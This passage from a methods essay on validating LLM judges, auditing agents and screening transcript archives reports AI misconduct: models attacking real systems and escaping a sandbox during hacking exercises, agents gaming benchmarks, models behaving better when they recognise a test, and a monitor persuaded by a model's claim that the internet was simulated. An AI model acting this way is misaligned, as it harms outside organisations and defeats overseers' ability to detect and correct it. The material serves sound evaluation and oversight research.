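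| 6 | Staff could use a list by branch. | Write overdue.txt | Artifact creation | Own project |
| 7 | Nobody asked for this. What am I when no one wants anything? | Read overdue.txt | Exploration | Reflecting |
| 8 | I will put that into a poem. | Run Python to print a poem about waiting | Code execution | Reflecting |
| 9 | Maybe a new folder. | Create an empty folder | Artifact creation | Something else |
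| 10 | I am done. | Finish | Termination | Stopping |

The judge gives the three code-execution turns three different labels because the agent used Python to analyze data in one, test the sandbox in another and print a poem in the third. The rule's "code execution" label is correct for all three, since Python ran each time. It would mislead only a reader who took it to mean technical work.

The rule does worse on reflection. It finds one reflective turn and the judge finds two, with none in common, so comparing only the counts would overstate their agreement. The rule picked turn 2 because of the word "purpose" and missed turn 7, which contains none of its keywords. Deleting "purpose" from the list would correct the label on turn 2 but might miss real reflection in other runs, so the researcher should test the change on different transcripts.

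The judge's labels depend on how much of the transcript it can read. Without the visible reasoning, turn 7 shows only an agent opening its own file. If the judge had seen turn 5 but not turn 6, it might have answered "looking around", because only the finished list shows what the branch names were for. Turn 8 is arguable even with the full transcript, and the same judge might label it differently a second time. A researcher could reasonably use rules to count files, Python calls and finishes, and use the judge only to label the purpose of the actions.

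These disagreements do not always affect the final count. Under the earlier definition, an agent "becomes philosophical" if the second half of the run has at least three philosophical turns, each with two or more sentences on the subject. The rule labels no turns in the second half as reflective and the judge labels two, so this run is a "no" either way. With one more turn like the seventh, the judge's broad label would reach three, and a researcher who counted that label instead of applying the full definition would record a "yes".

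## Checking the labels and correcting the rates

When a rule and a judge disagree about a turn, a person has to read it and decide which label is right. Doing this for a whole sample of transcripts shows how often the judge makes mistakes and what kind it makes. The researcher can then correct the rate for those mistakes, though the quality of the sample limits how accurate the correction can be.

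### Comparing a judge with human readers

The sample should contain only transcripts that weren't used to write the codebook or the judge's question. Readers label these transcripts using the codebook, and the researcher compares their labels with the judge's. Dubois and colleagues recommend giving readers the transcripts in random order, without telling them the judge's answers or what result the researcher expects. One careful reader is enough for an objective question, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but questions that require judgment need several.

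Suppose people read 1,000 open-ended runs and find 20 in which the agent tried to contact someone outside the test. A judge labels the same runs.

| | People say yes | People say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Judge says no | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the judge flags, here 18/20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other runs that the judge leaves unflagged, here 931/980, or 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here only 18/67, or 27%.

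The true rate is 2%, but the judge flags 6.7% of runs, and nearly three in four of those flags are wrong. Runs without the behavior outnumber runs with it by 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more false flags than there are real cases. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is misleading here because it is 94.9% for this judge but would be 98% for one that always answered "no".

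Many papers report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and sensitivity $S$ as $2PS/(P+S)$ and is high only when both are high. The judge in the table scores 0.41. Dubois and colleagues report 0.998 for their refusal judge on 400 transcripts of assigned hacking exercises. One researcher supplied the human labels, which the team considered acceptable because refusals are fairly objective. The score is for the version of the judge that preceded their broader definition of indirect refusal.

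### Agreement beyond chance

Two readers who label at random still agree some of the time, and if almost every answer is "no", they agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected when each reader gives the same number of yeses as before but assigns them at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, $p_o$ is 0.949 and $p_e$ is $0.02 \times 0.067 + 0.98 \times 0.933 = 0.916$, which gives a kappa of about 0.40.

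Kappa also depends on how common the behavior is. The judge in the next table always has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| True rate | Share flagged | Precision | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% | 94.9% | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% | 95.0% | 0.03 |

A low kappa can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the behavior is rare. A study should also report sensitivity and specificity, which help distinguish these two cases.

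Raw agreement can make a judge look much better than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks, with 541,000 judgments in total. For every model, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more readers. It averages agreement over all pairs of readers and calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often the whole group used each label.

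### When human readers disagree

How well raters agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. Kozachek and Srivastava used sandbox runs for comparison, most of which had no task. Four raters labeled turns from these runs by type of action and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88.

The seven practitioners first applied the nine turn labels to 30 public-service runs, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same. Kappa between the practitioners and the model was above 0.9 for four of the labels, including exploration and reflection. Nine narrower questions replaced the other five labels, and the practitioners and the model answered them on 289 runs. Kappa reached the researchers' target of 0.61 on seven of the nine questions.

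| Question | Kappa between two people | Kappa between a person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| System security | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| How substantial the agent's output was | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the human ratings, because no judge can agree with two people who give different answers about the same run. The figures also don't show that the model rates runs more accurately than people do. Only 59 runs had two human ratings, and the researchers revised the codebook on those runs before the model rated them again. The revision could bring the model's answers closer to the human ones, but it couldn't change how well the people agreed with each other. After the revision, kappa between people and model on a question about work roles rose from 0.50 to 0.63, though it might be lower on new runs.

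Kozachek and Srivastava also tried to make "substantial" more objective by having the model count ten checkable details instead of giving a score from 1 to 5. After they sorted both measures into the same three levels, agreement was lower for the count (0.22) than for the score (0.35). Partly for this reason, they checked the agents' files against the records instead of relying on ratings of quality.

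The labeling procedure can also raise agreement. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had two people label each of 1,184 failed runs on assigned coding tasks, and report kappas of 0.78 to 0.94. Both people worked from labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6. They read the complete transcripts and made the final decisions, so the labels may well be good, but two people who start from the same draft can easily miss the same mistake. Labeling a few dozen runs without the draft would show how much it affects agreement.

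### Where scanners succeed and fail

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on agent transcripts in unusual detail. All the runs had assigned tasks, and the scanners looked for flaws in the tests rather than habits of the agents. The four flaws were access to the answer, broken tools, tasks an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about the answer's format. Two judge models used the same prompts to score each transcript from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counted as a flag. The results below come from transcripts not used to develop the scanners.

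| Flaw | Judge model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 62% |
| Guessable task | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% | 62% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% | 69% |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 97% | 37% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 89% | 31% |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 16% |
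| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | 12% |

The scanners found real flaws, some of them apparently unreported before. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, an agent had to run three programs and read the labels off the final plot. It found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs. In a coding benchmark, an agent searched the project's history, found the official fix and copied it, including the comments. When the scanners flagged few runs of a benchmark, people also rarely found flaws.

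The judges did worst at detecting broken tools, where GPT-5.4 was 88% accurate but only 16% of its flags were right. Commands often fail in agent runs, and a judge has to know how a test should work to tell which failures matter. CORE-Bench leaves some software uninstalled on purpose because installing it is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported this as a fault. In another benchmark, a language model plays a customer, and GPT-5.4 treated the customer's remarks as leaked answers. Sonnet 4.6 made neither mistake. The judge in an open-ended study needs similar background information, such as which folders the experimenter locked on purpose.

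A scanner's results also depend on what the agent reveals. Mohl and colleagues planted answers in some tasks, but the agents often did the work in good faith anyway, leaving little sign of the leak in the transcripts. When the researchers told agents to announce that they had the answer, the scanners almost always flagged it. In an open-ended study, a model that explains itself at length could therefore receive more labels than one that does the same things without comment.

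The human labels have weaknesses too. The readers could see the scanners' output for these transcripts, which may have biased their labels toward the scanners' answers. They sometimes disagreed about what counted as a flaw, and they may have missed some flaws.

### Finding enough real cases

Estimating a judge's sensitivity takes many confirmed cases. If the judge catches 85 of 100 confirmed cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 77% to 91%. If 10% of transcripts are true cases, finding 100 of them in a random sample means reading about 1,000 transcripts.

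Mohl and colleagues limited the reading by choosing about 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, where that many existed, then weighted the results to correct for oversampling flagged transcripts. Readers confirmed unclear answer formats in 20 transcripts, of which GPT-5.4 had flagged 14, or 70%. After weighting, its sensitivity was only 25% (95% interval 13% to 51%), because each missed case represented many unflagged transcripts that nobody had read.

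### Judges can agree and be wrong

Running a judge twice, or using two judges, is much cheaper than recruiting readers, but it measures only consistency. On the transcripts used to develop the answer-access scanner, repeated runs of GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 and with people at 0.50. This version of kappa gives more weight to larger differences on the 0-to-3 scale. On broken tools, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 agreed with each other at only 0.18.

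Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a label needs checking, but agreement is less informative because judges can share an error. The scanners wrongly flagged almost every run of a hacking benchmark for possible access to the answer, probably because finding hidden information is part of the task. Pilditch and colleagues point out that judges forced to choose from a list with no suitable category may all pick the same wrong one. Repeatable answers can also be biased, since a judge that always chose the first option would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found that judges with highly repeatable answers often had a strong position bias, favoring answers because of where they appeared.

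High agreement may also cover only the easy cases. Pilditch and colleagues used rules and a judge to label why agents had opened shared files during one long run. The judge gave the same label all five times for 78% of the 214 file accesses it labeled. But the full set had 922 accesses, and the purpose of 558 remained unclear.

Combining judges can help, though perhaps less than early tests suggest. Mohl and colleagues averaged the two models' scores and rounded down. This raised precision in detecting access to the answer to 79% on the development transcripts, from 49% and 52% for the separate models. On the test transcripts, precision was 64%, only slightly above Sonnet 4.6's 62%.

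### Correcting the rate

If the researcher knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the share of runs it flags. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity, $q_0$ the specificity and $p$ the flagged share. The flags consist of real cases that the judge catches and other runs that it flags by mistake:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

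$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In the example, this is $(0.067+0.95-1)/(0.90+0.95-1) = 0.017/0.85$, which recovers the true rate of 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and it applies to any imperfect yes-or-no test.

In practice, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are estimates too. Suppose the judge labels $n$ runs, and a separate validation set contains $m_1$ runs with the behavior and $m_0$ without it. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

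$$\frac{1}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

The three terms in brackets come from the number of runs, the estimated sensitivity and the estimated specificity. For a rare behavior, $\theta^2$ is tiny and $(1-\theta)^2$ is almost 1, so the last term dominates. With 10,000 runs and a validation set of 50 positives and 100 negatives, the corrected rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 5 points, almost all of it from having only 100 negatives. With 2,000 negatives, the margin would be about 1.3 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for choosing how many positives and negatives to label to make the interval as short as possible.

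When the behavior is rare, having people read every flagged run is often easier. In 10,000 runs, that means reading 670 transcripts and confirming about 180 cases. This removes the false alarms, so dividing 180 by the sensitivity of 90% gives a total of 200 cases, or 2% of runs. If the sensitivity estimate came from 45 catches among 50 known cases, its Wilson interval is 79% to 96%, which puts the total between about 190 and 230. The 50 known cases must include some that the judge missed, so people still have to read unflagged runs.

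The final interval has to include the uncertainty from the validation set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from outside agent research, in which a judge decided whether items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. To get an interval, the researchers resampled the 82 papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity from the ranges consistent with 70 and 94 test pairs, applied the formula, and repeated this 10,000 times. Their main stated assumption is that the error rates measured on the validation pairs, which were built around AI reviews, also hold when the judge compares human reviews with each other, where they could differ.

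The correction is unreliable when a judge is barely better than guessing, because the denominator is then small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a small denominator makes the estimate unstable and can make the interval much wider. For Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools, the denominator is $0.17+0.92-1 = 0.09$, so a one-point error in the flagged share becomes an 11-point error in the corrected rate. The formula can even give a negative rate when the judge flags a smaller share of runs than its estimated false-alarm rate.

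A judge that flags nothing may be missing the behavior. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge in a commercial system where agents handle transactions. It puts the judge's sensitivity at about 20%, counted by type of defect, and reports that the judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations. Correcting a flagged rate of zero for sensitivity still gives zero, whatever the true rate is. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 clean transcripts if the reader misses nothing. Mohl and colleagues calculate that it takes 119 with a judge of 50% sensitivity, assuming that people check every flag. At 20% sensitivity, the same calculation gives 299.

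A judge may make more mistakes on one model's transcripts than on another's, which can distort comparisons between them. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 2%, and the judge has 90% sensitivity on both, but 95% specificity on the first and 90% on the second. It will flag 6.7% of the first model's runs and 11.6% of the second's. Collecting more runs would only make this false difference look more certain. The validation set should therefore include enough runs from every model in the comparison to detect a difference in specificity of this size.

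### Asking judges about inner states

None of these checks works when nobody knows the right answer. For example, after the ten cycles of Szeider's runs without a task, each of the six models continued each of the 18 histories and rated its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). Usually a different model had written the history. Scores for the same histories ranged from 1 to 9 depending on the model, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23.

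| Model | Average score it gave | Average score its histories received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

A study using a single judge would have found almost no signs of experience with GPT-5 but plenty with Sonnet 4. Most models rated Sonnet 4's histories highest, so the scores are not pure noise. But the high ratings may reflect how much talk of feelings and selfhood those histories contained, which is not evidence that the feelings exist. Averaging the six models' scores wouldn't help, because the average would still depend on which models were in the panel.

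A better question is whether the agent writes that it has experiences. Two people can answer that by reading the transcript, so a researcher can measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Other influences on a judge

Judges sometimes favor their own outputs or those of similar models. Dubois and colleagues note that the size of this bias varies between data sets and recommend measuring it in the data at hand. One way is to have judges from two companies label the same runs, then compare each judge's labels with human labels separately for each agent model.

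Another bias is a preference for longer answers, but it seems to have shrunk. Norman and colleagues measured it at below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, whereas papers from 2023 reported effects of 20% to 40%. These figures come from standard benchmarks for judges rather than agent transcripts. For agents, transcript length is probably the greater concern, and Dubois and colleagues list its effect on scanners as a question that still needs research. A validation set should include some of the longest runs, and the researcher should check whether sensitivity is lower for them.

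An agent's stated reasons for its actions can also sway judges, so the set should include runs where those reasons conflict with the log.

A label's name, as well as its definition, can affect how the judge applies it. "Boundary probing", for example, sounds more sinister than "tries a blocked import". Pilditch and colleagues' software can replace such names with neutral codes while leaving the definitions unchanged. The researcher runs the judge with both versions, then repeats the original version to see how many labels change without renaming. If renaming changes more labels than repeating does, the judge is probably responding to the names.

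A new judge model needs its own validation because it may interpret the same question differently. Results from another study are a poor guide to choosing a judge model. In Norman and colleagues' tests, some judges moved as many as 14 places in a ranking of 21 between benchmarks.

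## Auditing agents and the screening of large archives

A judge can only label existing transcripts, and the model may never have been in the situation that would bring out a behavior. In an automated audit, another language model (the auditor) creates such situations and converses with the model under test (the target). A company may also need to find the few transcripts that matter among hundreds of millions of old ones. In both cases the search may find nothing, and the researcher then has to work out how strongly that suggests there was nothing to find.

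### How an automated audit runs

An audit session starts with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of what the auditor should investigate. For an open-ended study, it might read: "Give the target a folder of library records and no task. See whether it looks for files outside the folder."

1. The auditor writes a system prompt for the target and decides which tools the target will appear to have.
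2. It sends an opening message in the role of the user.
3. The target replies, perhaps with a request to list the files. No files exist, so the auditor makes up a list and returns it as the tool's result.
4. The exchange continues until the auditor ends it or reaches a limit on turns. In some software the auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. A judge reads the whole transcript and scores it on many dimensions, such as deception, flattery and willingness to cause harm.

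Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, works this way. Anthropic's first published trial of it tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic also runs a similar internal audit before releasing a model and reports the scores in the model's system card.

Writing a seed takes a few minutes, while building a realistic folder of records can take days. But two sessions from the same seed can have different system prompts, files and messages, so a difference between them may come from the auditor. Sessions from one seed also resemble each other more than sessions from different seeds. If an audit runs 1,000 seeds twice each, and the correlation between the two sessions is 0.5, the design effect is 1.5 and the 2,000 sessions provide about as much information as 1,333 independent ones.

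Even with the same seeds, auditor and judge, two models can end up in quite different situations, because the auditor reacts to what each target does. A researcher who finds something interesting in an audit can save the system prompt and files from that session and run every model on them without the auditor.

The auditor's messages are a particular problem for open-ended runs. If the auditor asks "What would you like to do next?", any project that follows is partly a response to the question, just as the projects of Szeider's agents were partly responses to their operator's replies. The seed should therefore tell the auditor to supply only tool results. The auditor still decides what is in the files, so the researcher should check whether anything in them already suggested the target's project.

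### What an audit score measures

Let $s$ be a kind of situation, $w_s$ the share of audit sessions that put the target in that situation, and $P(B \mid s)$ the chance of the behavior there. The rate in the audit is

$$\sum_s w_s\,P(B \mid s)$$

The rate in ordinary use has the same form, but its weights depend on what users do rather than on which seeds someone wrote for the audit. The invented figures below show how much the two rates can differ.

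| Situation | Chance of the behavior | Share of audit sessions | Share of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.01% | 20% | 98.9% |
| Conflicting instructions | 2% | 80% | 1% |
| Impossible task | 30% | 0% | 0.1% |
| All situations | | **1.6%** | **0.06%** |

The audit's rate is about 27 times the rate in use, because the seeds concentrate on difficult situations. But no seed covers the impossible tasks, so the audit misses the cause of half of the cases in use. If a later model scored 3% with the same seeds, auditor and judge, that would be evidence that it is more prone to the behavior in the situations tested, but it would not be evidence about other situations.

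Anthropic found a gap of this kind in 2026, after Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that had no solution within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution and expects that other gaps remain.

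### Testing auditors on planted behaviors

Researchers can measure how much an auditor misses by giving it a model with a known problem. One team trains a model to have an odd habit or a hidden goal, and an auditor that hasn't been told what it is tries to find it. Human auditors can attempt each such model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. A language-model auditor can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can measure its success rate.

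In 2025, Anthropic tested three auditing agents like this.

| Agent | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Uncover the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret | Succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many parallel attempts |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behavior that the researchers name | In 88% of runs, the test told models with the behavior from models without it |
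| Breadth-first auditor | Look for anything concerning, in hundreds of conversations | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviors |

The breadth-first auditor is the closest of the three to a release audit. Anthropic built it for its assessment of the Claude 4 models, where it found the "spiritual bliss" conversations. It found 7 of 10 behaviors by searching widely and producing many possibly concerning transcripts, which a person then had to review. That success rate therefore measures the agent and the reviewer together. It would have been lower if nobody had had time to read the transcripts, or if the reviewer had dismissed an odd one as noise.

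The 95% Wilson interval for 7 of 10 is 40% to 89%. Even this interval is valid only for a random sample, and the ten behaviors were not a random sample of the problems a model might have. Anthropic warns that planted behaviors may differ from those that arise by accident in training. They could be easier to find if the training that plants them makes them appear reliably, or harder if it also teaches the model to hide them.

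Anthropic used the same hidden-goal model to develop and test the investigator, so 42% may be too high for a new model. Single investigators tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, which combining many attempts helped to correct. They also relied heavily on tools for examining the target's internals and searching its training data, which outside researchers usually don't have. The evaluation builder failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviors, where researchers would most like help.

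Auditors built on current models are probably better than these. But the targets have improved too, and some of them now recognize an audit.

### Targets that recognize a test

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are one model with two levels of safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of their system card, lists a test of the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, the sites from which programmers download shared code. Mythos 5 had done this in the most serious of the hacking incidents, so the pre-release tests now cover at least one situation that earlier audits had not anticipated.

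The card also reports a rise in awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that an investigator with tools for reading the target's internal activity reviews each audit transcript. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 whether the target treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects this awareness to a concrete choice.

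| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages come from a language model's reading of another model's internals, and nobody has a correct answer to check them against. They are more useful for comparing models than as absolute figures.

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior, in either direction. The objection is a serious one. Suppose the judge finds harmful behavior in 5% of audit transcripts, and awareness affected a choice in 43% of them. If the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, all of the harm is in the other 57% of transcripts, and the rate there is $5/57$, or 8.8%. But a model may also behave worse when it thinks nothing is real, as some of the Claude models in the hacking exercises may have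 done. In the extreme case, all of the harm is in the transcripts with awareness, and the rate in the others is zero. A score of 5% is therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 8.8% in situations that the model takes to be real.

A scenario that looks artificial may also be more tempting, so comparing the two groups of transcripts would not settle the matter. It is better to keep the scenario and change only the clue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an assigned task designed to tempt models to cheat and added one sentence to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

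| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheats less than the older one in both cases, by 23 points without the sentence and 46 points with it. The result comes from one very obvious trap, tested over a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, a stray phrase from an auditor could change a model's score more than a new generation of training does.

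### Searching an archive in stages

In screening, unlike auditing, the transcripts already exist and the model has no auditor to react to. The difficulty is the number of transcripts. If a judge costs $0.02 per transcript, judging 481 million would cost about $9.6 million. If a cheap filter first reduced them to 9.2 million, judging those would cost about $184,000.

The two transcript counts come from Anthropic's 2026 search of its own archive. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for anything similar in its own hacking exercises. It reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents, involving six runs, by the next day. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

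That first search was quick partly because an AI agent did the searching. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling material for the evaluators at METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training environments, sub-agent logs and evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed all the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

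The four incidents involved seven runs. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts does not give a meaningful rate, because in many of those transcripts the model had no instruction to attack anything or no way to reach the internet.

Even a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless transcript in a thousand would raise about 9,200 false alarms across 9.2 million transcripts. The flagged transcripts may need another stage of screening, such as a stronger judge with a narrower question, before people read them.

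### When the transcript persuades the reader

A judge can also fail on the transcripts that matter most. After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether several of its monitoring systems would have caught them. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behavior reliably. But a new set of offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated and concluded that no real harm was occurring.

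People make the same mistake. When peralice skimmed runs in which a grader had marked Fable 5.2 as cheating, the model's explanations made the grader look faulty. Closer reading showed that the numbers the model used to describe its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the differences mattered.

As with summaries, one safeguard is to run the judge a second time on only the tool calls and results, then have a person read every transcript on which the two answers differ. The second pass will produce more false alarms, since harmless actions can look suspicious when the judge can't see the agent's reasons for them.

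### What the first stage misses

Suppose an archive of 1,000,000 transcripts contains 200 in which an agent contacted someone outside its test. The filter flags 20,000 transcripts and has a sensitivity of 80%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, and people remove its false alarms.

| Stage | Transcripts | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| After the filter | 20,000 | 160 |
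| After the judge and human check | 144 | 144 |

The sensitivity of the whole search is the product of the two stages' sensitivities, $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$. A perfect judge would raise the number of cases found from 144 to only 160, because the other 40 are among the 980,000 transcripts that the judge never receives. If the archive is also incomplete, the product must include the fraction of transcripts collected. With 90% collected, the search would find about 65% of the cases.

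The best protection is to filter for something the behavior requires. An agent can't attack a company over the internet without contacting an address, so Anthropic's filter should miss little, provided that the address appears in the log. In an open-ended study, a search for every use of an email tool would likewise catch agents that write to strangers. Agents that become philosophical leave no such sign, since they can do so in any words. For behavior like that, a researcher with a few thousand runs should skip the filter and have the judge read everything.

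When a filter is necessary, a random sample of the unflagged transcripts can estimate what it misses. If $U$ transcripts are unflagged and $k$ of the $n$ in the sample turn out to be real cases, the estimated number of missed cases is

$$U \times \frac{k}{n}$$

In the example, about one in 24,500 unflagged transcripts is a missed case, so a sample of 1,000 has only a 4% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3 in 1,000, or about 2,900 missed cases, although the whole archive contains only 200 cases.

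| Unflagged transcripts sampled, none a real case | Upper limit on missed cases, 980,000 unflagged | Upper limit, 472 million unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 290 | 140,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 14,000 |

The last column applies the same calculation to an archive the size of Anthropic's. The limits double if a judge with a sensitivity of 50% reads the sample.

Random sampling is a good check on common behaviors. If 2% of the transcripts that a keyword filter left unflagged contained refusals, a random sample of 1,000 of them would include about 20 refusals. Random sampling is almost useless for finding a handful of severe incidents. If the filter missed ten incidents among 472 million transcripts, a sample would need to include about 122 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

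For rare behavior, it makes more sense to take most of the sample from places where missed cases are likely, such as unflagged hacking exercises, and weight the results. Another option is to add a second filter that looks for a different sign. Suppose the first filter leads to 160 confirmed cases. A second filter, which looks for passwords in the tool results, leads to 100, and the first had already found 80 of them. If the first filter also catches 80% of all cases, the total is $160/0.8 = 200$. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals in a second catch.

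The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the second filter's cases are typical. If both filters tend to find blatant cases, the first filter's true sensitivity is below 80% and the total is above 200, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

A search can also be tested on known cases. Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents, but with so few cases, the exact confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 40% to 100%. The company also knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search. A harder test would be to have people who have not seen the filter write realistic incidents, hide them in the archive, and count how many the search finds. This would apply the planted-behavior test to the transcripts instead of the model.

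### An outside judgment

How much a clean search should reassure anyone depends on the chance that it would have found a problem. Suppose someone thinks it 10% likely that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and that a model without the flaw would always pass. If the audit would detect the flaw 70% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9} \approx 3\%$$

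If the audit would detect it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 8%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August uses evidence of this kind. It claims that, given the company's alignment assessment, severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior that is unknown to the company is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic had already raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

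On October 20, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

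Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its audits and searches without repeating any of them. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. The reviewers state that the company made no redactions and that its feedback led to minor changes in wording but changed none of their conclusions.

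Five days before this criticism, Anthropic had announced a change in such arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. METR had agreed to the October review before this arrangement and did not have that access for it. For its separate investigation of the hacking incidents, METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. With such access, outsiders could choose their own seeds for an audit and draw their own random sample of the transcripts that the company's filter did not flag.

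## How selection distorts what gets reported

Outside evaluators want to draw their own sample of transcripts because whoever picks the evidence influences the conclusion. An honest researcher with accurate labels and correct confidence intervals can still mislead readers, because the intervals describe only the runs in the final table and readers seldom learn how the researcher selected those runs.

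### Where selection enters

Suppose a team wants to know what an agent does when given a folder of records and no task. The team makes choices at every stage, and each choice can distort the result.

| Choice | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | The team tries 50 folders and describes the two with odd behavior |
| Runs | It calls a dull batch a pilot and leaves it out, or adds runs until the rate looks high |
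| Transcript | It prints the most striking of 20 runs |
| Lines | It quotes two strange sentences from 50 turns |
| Judge and codebook | It tries four definitions and keeps the one with the clearest result |
| Publication | It never writes up a study that found nothing |

Most of these choices are easy to defend individually. A team has to print some transcript, and an early batch may really have been a pilot. Publication can mislead even when every team behaves well. If 20 teams test an effect that doesn't exist, on average one of them will get a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, and that team has the most reason to publish.

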